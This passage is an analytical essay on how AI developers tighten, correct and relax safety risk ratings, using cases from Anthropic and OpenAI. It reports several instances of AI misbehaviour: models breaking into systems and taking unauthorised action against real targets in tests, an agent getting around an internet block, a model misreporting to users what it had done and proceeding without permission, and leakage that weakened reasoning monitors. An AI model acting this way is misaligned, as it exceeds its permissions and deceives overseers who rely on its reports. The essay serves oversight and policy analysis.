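The incidents weakened claim 5 most directly. For internal use, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then stop the rest. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so the second and third steps had failed in practice.

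Anthropic concluded from the first six claims that the risk it had analysed was very low, but rated it "low due to increased uncertainty". According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

This sounds contradictory, but it need not be. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at 2 in 10,000, and the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 50 in 10,000. Its overall estimate is then:

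0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 in 10,000

On the invented scale, the argument supports "very low", but the rating should be "low". Even a 1 in 16 chance that the argument is wrong would change the rating. A rating should account for this possibility, and Anthropic was right to do so. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone would justify "low".

According to ai.rud.is, the main cause of the change was the UK AI Security Institute's test in late July, in which ten of 122 runs, mostly with Mythos 5, led to unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report, so it had good reason to be uncertain. It couldn't have recalculated the rating properly without the transcripts, and a precautionary change was the best it could do.

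Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's own argument never supported a rating of "very low". In claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least "low" whatever the other claims show. If he is right, Anthropic only corrected this mistake in August and did not add any caution.

The objection seems correct as the claims are written. Anthropic could reply that "low" in claim 8 is ordinary English, not a level on its scale, and it had used such words loosely in its February report. But this defence would be awkward, since readers would then need to know when a word is a rating. Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the risk "medium", though he acknowledged that nobody has strictly defined the levels. METR later accepted "low" but had doubts about the method.

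People inside Anthropic also disagreed about the decision to tighten the rating. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft of the report. The model wrote that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, and that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the model's criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail.

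The new rating changed little by itself. Anthropic's policy required no extra safeguard when the risk went from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic built stronger monitors and controls that summer, but the incidents gave it reason to do so regardless of the rating. The change mainly affected readers, who learned that the company had become less sure of its models, and later ratings, which now started from "low".

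A developer that makes a rating more cautious because of uncertainty should recalculate it once the findings arrive. By 9 September Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and that one of its monitors would probably have missed the attack. "Low" may still have been the right rating, but these findings were now part of the reason for it, along with the remaining uncertainty.

### One model or every model with the fault

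Anthropic often rates a new model by comparing it with an older one, so a mistake in one rating can carry over to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| By June | Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Mythos Preview |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
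| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August | Mythos 5 and Model 2, in the Risk Report | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1; Opus 5.5 | Low |

In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk. It reasoned that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its risk rating for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. The premise about Fable 5 no longer held, so the argument no longer supported the rating of Opus 5, even if nothing had gone wrong with Opus 5 itself.

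Anthropic could have argued for Opus 5 separately. It had the best results of any Claude model on the company's automated behaviour audit. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions or reach unauthorised services in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. But Anthropic described that rate as comparable to Mythos 5's, and that comparison was less reassuring once people knew what Mythos 5 had done.

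Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.8 also relied on an earlier model's. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its assessment of the risk "remains unchanged" from the one for Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, says Anthropic published no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. The post argues that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence allowed, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

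When an incident undermines one model's rating, the developer should lower every rating that relies on it, unless separate evidence supports that rating. This is stricter than changing one model's rating at a time, but it puts the work on the developer, which knows how its models are related.

Models can also share a fault to different degrees. Anthropic discovered that the process for scoring its models during training had sometimes been able to see their private reasoning, which can make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. As Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic estimated the share of training episodes affected:

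| Model | Training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 2.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% |

Mythos Preview had about 25 times the exposure of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor. Mowshowitz treats the figures as minimums because Anthropic previously thought it had fixed the problem, then found more. It would make sense to tighten the ratings of the Mythos models first and check the other models before deciding whether to tighten theirs. Nobody knows how much exposure is harmless, so a low percentage justifies testing a model later, but not skipping it.

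### Correcting a past rating

Anthropic also changed its published rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that its biological filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for eleven months, during about 133 million exchanges.

The filters had left no record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during those months. According to The Next Web, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can prevent them. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

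The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic thought that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That person's dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts where they would have appeared. Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378, by the same kind of arithmetic as for clean trials. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

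Anthropic was reassured partly because most of the conversations were short, and it expects serious help with a weapon to take many sessions. Mowshowitz agrees that long use is more dangerous but thinks a single conversation could matter if it solved the one problem holding an attacker back.

Although it had found no harm, Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It was right to do this, because a rating describes how likely harm was, and a weakness can go unfixed for a long time without causing any.

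Mowshowitz also thinks that the possibility of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about. Another example had already come to light in April, when Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. This helps explain why Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in August, even though the original filters were running again.

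Correcting old ratings is useful because later ratings often refer to them and outsiders use them to judge how reliable the developer's assessments are. If Anthropic had changed only the August rating, readers would have thought that the risk had risen since February, when in fact the February rating had been too low.

A developer should revise an old rating if the fault already existed when it gave the rating, even if nobody could have been expected to find it. If the danger appeared later, changing the next rating is enough. By this test, February's misalignment rating also needs review, because the break-in that Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January.

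The correction should also be easy to find. The filters were running again in April, but Anthropic didn't publish the corrected rating until August. In between, the Opus 5 card described the risk from known weapons as "low but still not negligible" and referred readers to the latest Risk Report for the reasons. That report's summary table still listed the risk as "very low", and the passage in the card didn't mention the difference. A dated note on the February report would have been clearer, such as "Published as very low in February 2026. Corrected to low because filters were off on contractors' platforms."

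### Warning signs without an incident

A developer sometimes learns that a model is less safe before anything goes wrong. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had decided against this, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two respects. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra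 model release over safety concerns*).

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and the two changes may be connected. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits, so a developer that sees a large improvement in persistence should check whether the model has also become more willing to ignore instructions.

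These were only test results. That month, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this incident involved a different model.

Re-rating a model that nobody outside the company will use might seem unnecessary, because ratings exist to guide decisions and OpenAI had already made the most cautious decision about release. Withholding the model also protected customers more than Anthropic's new rating did, since that rating left every model on sale.

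But staff may go on using a model that their company has withheld from the public. Jackson (2026) says in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI also plans to develop future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model. If the tendencies came from the base model, they could return in those versions. Outsiders would learn about this risk from a published rating, while a cancelled release might lead them to think the problem had gone away.

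Related models that are already on sale also need attention. Jackson points out that GPT-6 Astra stayed available when GPT-6.1 was cancelled, although on the same day the UK's AI Security Institute published evidence that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but according to Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on testing alignment, it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

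A developer that withholds a model should still re-rate it, because the two steps protect different people. OpenAI should have published a rating along with its decision, including the size of each regression, the limits on internal use, and the result that would allow a release. Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar is. OpenAI's framework has no misalignment rating, so the company would first have to add one.

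A warning sign won't always change the level. In the earlier example, suppose a regression in tests doubles the chance of a dangerous tendency from 0.02 to 0.04. The risk rises from 2 to 4 in 10,000, which is still "very low". The developer should publish the increase anyway, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview in April. Otherwise, a second small regression could push the risk over the boundary, and the change in rating would look sudden.

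### Whether quick lowering punishes disclosure

A developer that reports its own failures and promptly lowers its safety rating may look worse than one that says nothing. If it loses customers or faces investigations as a result, its staff may put less effort into finding the next failure.

Some evidence supports this worry. The OECD's AI incident monitor listed Anthropic's raised risk rating as an incident or hazard in its own right. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called what Anthropic had disclosed about its break-ins "troubling on its own terms" and noted that nothing in the company's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which counts against the suspicion that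 OpenAI wanted publicity.

But most of these problems came from the failures, not from the speed of the new rating. Members of Congress sent Anthropic their first letter on 10 August, four days before it tightened the rating. They would have had the same questions if Anthropic had kept "very low", and would probably also have asked why the rating hadn't changed. The users who talked of leaving OpenAI were reacting to a cancelled release, and OpenAI hadn't changed any rating.

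Openness also earned Anthropic some credit. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but the August one slightly improved his view of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal so many of them. One reader's approval does little to offset a congressional inquiry, but it shows that people can judge a failure separately from its disclosure.

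Disclosure also helps other developers. OpenAI's report, for example, prompted Anthropic to run its own search, and Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that others will check for the same gaps. But disclosure hurts the company that makes it. Regulators could partly correct this imbalance by requiring every large developer to run the same search and report the result, which would remove the advantage of companies that found nothing because they never looked.

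Whoever writes the rules also has to decide how much a worse rating should restrict the developer. Anthropic could raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without adding a safeguard or delaying a model. That made it easier to be honest, but it also made the rating less useful. If the change had automatically stopped all sales, the people inside the company who argued against it would have had a much stronger motive.

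The consequences of lowering a rating should probably grow with the size of the drop. A drop of one level could require the developer to retest related models, explain the change within 30 days, and let an outsider check the safeguard that failed. These duties are light enough that a company would have little reason to keep the old rating to avoid them. A larger drop could require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The consequences should also be heavier the longer the company waits after anyone there first has the evidence.

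## When a rating may be relaxed

If ratings could only get stricter, every model would eventually reach the top of the scale, and the ratings would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. Developers therefore need a way to relax a rating, and outsiders need a way to check that they did so for a good reason and not just for convenience.

A developer has good grounds to relax a rating if better tests show that a precautionary rating is stricter than necessary, if it has fixed and retested the fault that led to the rating, or if it finds that a measurement was wrong. A rating should not be relaxed only because it has become expensive to keep.

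### Good grounds and a bad one

A test that rules out a level removes the reason for a precautionary rating, but one test is rarely enough. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has reached a level. It builds a better test, on which a model at that level would score low only 5% of the time and a weaker model always would. If the model scores low, the chance that it has reached the level falls to:

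(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 2.1%

This chance is just above 1 in 51, the cut-off for a precautionary rating in the earlier example, so the developer can't relax the rating yet. A low score on another, equally good test would bring the chance down to about 0.1%, but only if the tests are independent. A model that deliberately did badly on one test would probably do the same on the other.

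Better measurement can also confirm a strict rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026 with the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra. It refuses fewer questions, so its scores measure the model's knowledge more fully. On the multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, Astra's refusals had left its score uncertain, between 63% and 90%. For GPT-Rosalind-6, the range narrowed to between 78% and 85%. The 80% threshold is still inside that range, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

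Repairing a fault justifies reversing only the part of a rating change that the fault caused. In the earlier example of a recalculated rating, weaker monitoring and a higher likelihood of a dangerous tendency together raised the risk from 2 to 24 in 10,000. If the developer fully restores the monitoring, the risk falls to 6 in 10,000, which is still "low" on that scale rather than "very low". To return to the old rating, the developer also has to deal with the tendency. Repairing a safeguard is never a reason to relax a capability rating.

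If safeguards disrupt legitimate work, that is a reason to re-examine the evidence or look for less restrictive safeguards, but it isn't evidence about the model. GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example of how a developer can reduce the disruption without changing the rating. It refused 9.4% of the questions on the know-how test, compared with Astra's 29.2%, so it should get in the way of biologists less often, but OpenAI offers it only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. This doesn't help researchers without an approved employer, but it is much better than lowering the rating of a model that is no less capable.

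Good evidence for relaxing a rating can coincide with commercial pressure to relax it, because a developer is most likely to pay for new tests when the rating is delaying a release. The results may still be sound, but outsiders should ask whether the developer set the pass mark before it saw the score, and whether it would have tightened the rating if the same test had shown greater risk.

### The reported downgrade of GPT-5

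The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI relaxed GPT-5's risk rating despite contrary evidence from its own staff. According to the report, OpenAI internally flagged the model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company downgraded the rating that autumn.

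The newspaper's sources included policy advisers, weapons researchers, and current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Some of them could therefore have known about an internal decision.

OpenAI's published documents show no downgrade. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, treats the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but described it as "on the cusp" of being able to. It treated the model as High mainly to prepare the organisation for stronger updates. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the card and left the rating in place.

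An unchanged system card is weak evidence that a rating hasn't changed, because the card gives the rating at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) is better evidence. In it, the company wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the updated model as High and applying the same safeguards, so it probably didn't lower the published level of its reasoning model that autumn.

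OpenAI may have lowered an internal label rather than the model's capability level. The Decoder describes the original flag as internal, and Business Today gives its wording as "potentially high-risk", which is not a level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could also have lowered its estimate of the risk left after safeguards, which would not affect the capability level.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have reclassified one of its faster models, which answer without long reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes that model as the first Instant model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity and biology. This is hard to reconcile with the November addendum, which covered GPT-5.1 Instant and made no exception for it. OpenAI may have meant only that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first to be High in both fields. Otherwise, the faster models had a lower rating than the addendum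 suggested.

OpenAI's reported replies don't address the downgrade. A spokesperson said that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains models to refuse harmful requests, and that it evaluates every model before release, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI also told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons.

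The point about poisons matters because OpenAI's High level concerns severe biological harm, and most poisons can't cause harm on that scale. But some users asked about spreading pathogens. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, retelling the Journal's story, adds that experts in biology and counterterrorism judged some of ChatGPT's answers lethally accurate. Such answers suggest that the model had dangerous knowledge and that its safeguards failed to block some of it.

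Whichever label OpenAI lowered, the timing is hard to defend without new test results. On 5 September, OpenAI invited outsiders to try to defeat GPT-5's biology safeguards and said it was still strengthening them (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). That was sensible, but a developer shouldn't relax a rating because of safeguards it is still working on. A better test of GPT-5 alone also couldn't have removed the main reason for the August precaution, which concerned future updates.

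It remains unknown which label OpenAI lowered, who approved the change, what evidence they had, and whether OpenAI removed any safeguards as a result. The Decoder also reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That would be consistent with OpenAI lowering the rating because it had become inconvenient, but The Decoder doesn't connect the two. The evidence justifies asking OpenAI for an explanation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed the rating for commercial reasons.

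### How many clean runs a return requires

After an incident, a developer may want to restore a model's old rating once the model has behaved well for long enough. The developer can work out in advance how long that is.

Suppose the developer believes that its model causes about 1 incident per 100,000 runs. Because it isn't sure, it writes its belief as a gamma distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of each possible incident rate. Two numbers determine the curve. The *shape* works like a count of incidents, and the *rate* works like a count of runs. (In this technical sense, "rate" does not mean how often incidents happen.) The developer's average estimate is:

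incidents per run = shape ÷ rate = 1 ÷ 100,000

This is a weak belief, worth about as much as having seen one incident in 100,000 runs. It leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3 per 100,000.

When new runs come in, the developer adds the incidents to the shape and the runs to the rate. If incidents are independent and equally likely in every run, this is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. Three incidents in the next 100,000 runs bring the shape to 4 and the rate to 200,000, so the estimate doubles to 2 per 100,000. To find the number of clean runs, *n*, that would bring it back to 1, the developer solves:

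4 ÷ (200,000 + *n*) = 1 ÷ 100,000, so *n* = 200,000

At the old estimate, the developer should expect three incidents in 300,000 runs. It has already done 100,000, so 200,000 remain. Each further incident would add another 100,000 runs.

| Stage | Shape | Rate | Average, per 100,000 runs | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 1 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
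| After 3 incidents in 100,000 runs | 4 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| After 100,000 clean runs | 4 | 300,000 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| After 200,000 clean runs | 4 | 400,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

To restore the old upper bound instead of the old average, the developer would need only about 59,000 clean runs, because having more data has made its estimate less uncertain. Either target is defensible, but the developer should choose one before it starts counting.

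The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. After a repair, the old runs come from a system that no longer exists, so the developer can give them less weight. If it counts all the old evidence at a quarter of its value, the shape falls from 4 to 1 and the rate from 200,000 to 50,000. The estimate is still 2 per 100,000, but it is less certain, and 50,000 clean runs on the repaired system would bring it back to 1 per 100,000.

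How much weight to give the old evidence is a matter of judgement, and a developer in a hurry will prefer to give it little. It may also want to delete the three incidents, because it has fixed their cause, but keep the clean runs. That would leave a shape of 1 and a rate of 200,000, or 0.5 incidents per 100,000 runs, so the model would look twice as safe as it did before the incidents. The developer therefore has to discount the clean runs along with the incidents. If it discards all the old evidence, including its original belief, it needs about 300,000 new clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 1 per 100,000.

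The runs counted should also resemble those in which the incidents happened. Antena 3 reports that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day. If OpenAI counted each of them as a run, it would collect 200,000 clean runs in about seven seconds, and almost none of them would test the fault. A run that appears clean may also contain an incident nobody noticed. If the developer's search catches only half of all incidents, the developer needs twice as many apparently clean runs.

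Deliberate tests can save most of this time. If the situation that caused the incidents comes up once in 1,000 runs, 200,000 ordinary runs test the repair about 200 times. The developer could set up 200 such situations on purpose much sooner, but would still need ordinary runs to find out whether the repair has caused a new problem elsewhere.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to them, according to Antena 3. The broadcaster doesn't name the models, but one was almost certainly Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and the model was available worldwide again the next day.

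The government therefore decided when the restrictions would end, while Anthropic decided to withdraw the model everywhere and then bring it back. This arrangement has an advantage over most rating decisions because the government didn't lose sales while the model was unavailable.

Antena 3 reports that the restrictions ended after Anthropic announced that it had eliminated the methods people used to bypass its safeguards. Neither account gives a test result, so readers can't tell whether officials tested the fix themselves or relied on what Anthropic told them.

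A developer can show that a repair stops the known methods by trying them again. These tests give little evidence about undiscovered methods, so people who had no part in the repair should also look for new ones. If 300 attempts all fail, that supports a success rate below 1% only for similar attempts.

Restoring access is also a different decision from relaxing a rating. Fable 5 was as capable on 1 July as it had been before the suspension, so there was no reason to change its capability ratings. Six weeks later, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating for the same underlying model. The model's return did not prove that it was safe in general, because the government had lifted restrictions connected with one set of problems and the new rating concerned another.

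### When the measurement was wrong

A score can turn out to be wrong even when the model and its safeguards haven't changed. In March 2026, in a correction connected with its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. It is also small compared with the uncertainty in some individual estimates, such as those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

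Still, a correction of that size could move a model across a threshold. Suppose a developer's threshold is 4.5 hours and the correction lowers its model's score from 5 hours to 4. The developer may relax the rating if it chose that threshold for reasons unrelated to METR's estimates, such as the length of a real attack. But if it chose 4.5 hours because an earlier model with that score had seemed borderline, it has to correct the earlier score too. The same 20% cut lowers the threshold to 3.6 hours, and the new model is still above it.

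Two flaws in the same test can also push scores in opposite directions. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, looked at 138 that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which made models look weaker. But leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which made them look stronger. A developer could correct only for the problems seen in training to get a less capable rating, or only for the faulty checks to advertise its model.

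A developer should stop relying on a test this unreliable, as OpenAI decided to do. A high score on it no longer shows that a model has reached a level, but discarding the score isn't evidence that the model falls short, so the developer should keep the existing rating until other tests can replace the missing evidence. It should examine those tests just as carefully. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

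Whether a corrected score justifies relaxing a rating depends on the reason for the correction as well as its size. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6. SecureBio had measured the original score with web search switched on, but the models in the comparison had no web search. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to what a user with a search engine could achieve, so this correction gives no reason to relax Astra's rating.

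### Conditions for relaxing a rating in public

If OpenAI had published a dated notice in autumn 2025, outsiders would know which of GPT-5's labels had changed and could judge the reason. A developer that relaxes a rating should meet these conditions:

1. **Set the way back early.** When it tightens a rating, the developer should state what evidence would let it return, including the number and kind of clean runs. It will be harder to set a convenient target before anyone knows the results.
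2. **Give the change and its ground.** The notice should name the model, the field, both levels and the evidence that has changed. The developer should apply the same wording of the threshold to both levels, because a reworded threshold doesn't make a model safer.
3. **Publish the unfavourable results too.** Readers need to see the tests that pointed towards keeping the stricter rating, and why the developer gave them less weight.
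4. **Deal with open reports first.** If staff are still finding problematic answers, the developer should explain those answers before it relaxes the rating. Any employee should be able to put such a report in front of the person who decides.
5. **Disclose the stakes.** The developer should state which releases or customers the stricter rating was holding up, and have an outside reviewer check the evidence.
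6. **Remove safeguards gradually.** The developer should keep monitoring after it relaxes the rating, and name the result that would make it restore the stricter one.

The same conditions should apply to any internal label that determines which safeguards a model gets. The notice can omit details that would help someone make a weapon, but the level and the reason for changing it rarely need to be secret.

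A developer may hesitate to tighten a rating, especially as a precaution, if it knows that relaxing it will be slow. The wait should therefore depend on why the rating is being relaxed. A developer can correct an arithmetic mistake the same day, as long as it shows the old and new figures. When it gives a precautionary rating, it can set a date for better tests, and relax the rating then if they rule out that level. Relaxing a rating after a fault is repaired should usually take longest, because the developer has already been wrong once about how the system behaves and needs time to find out whether it is wrong again.
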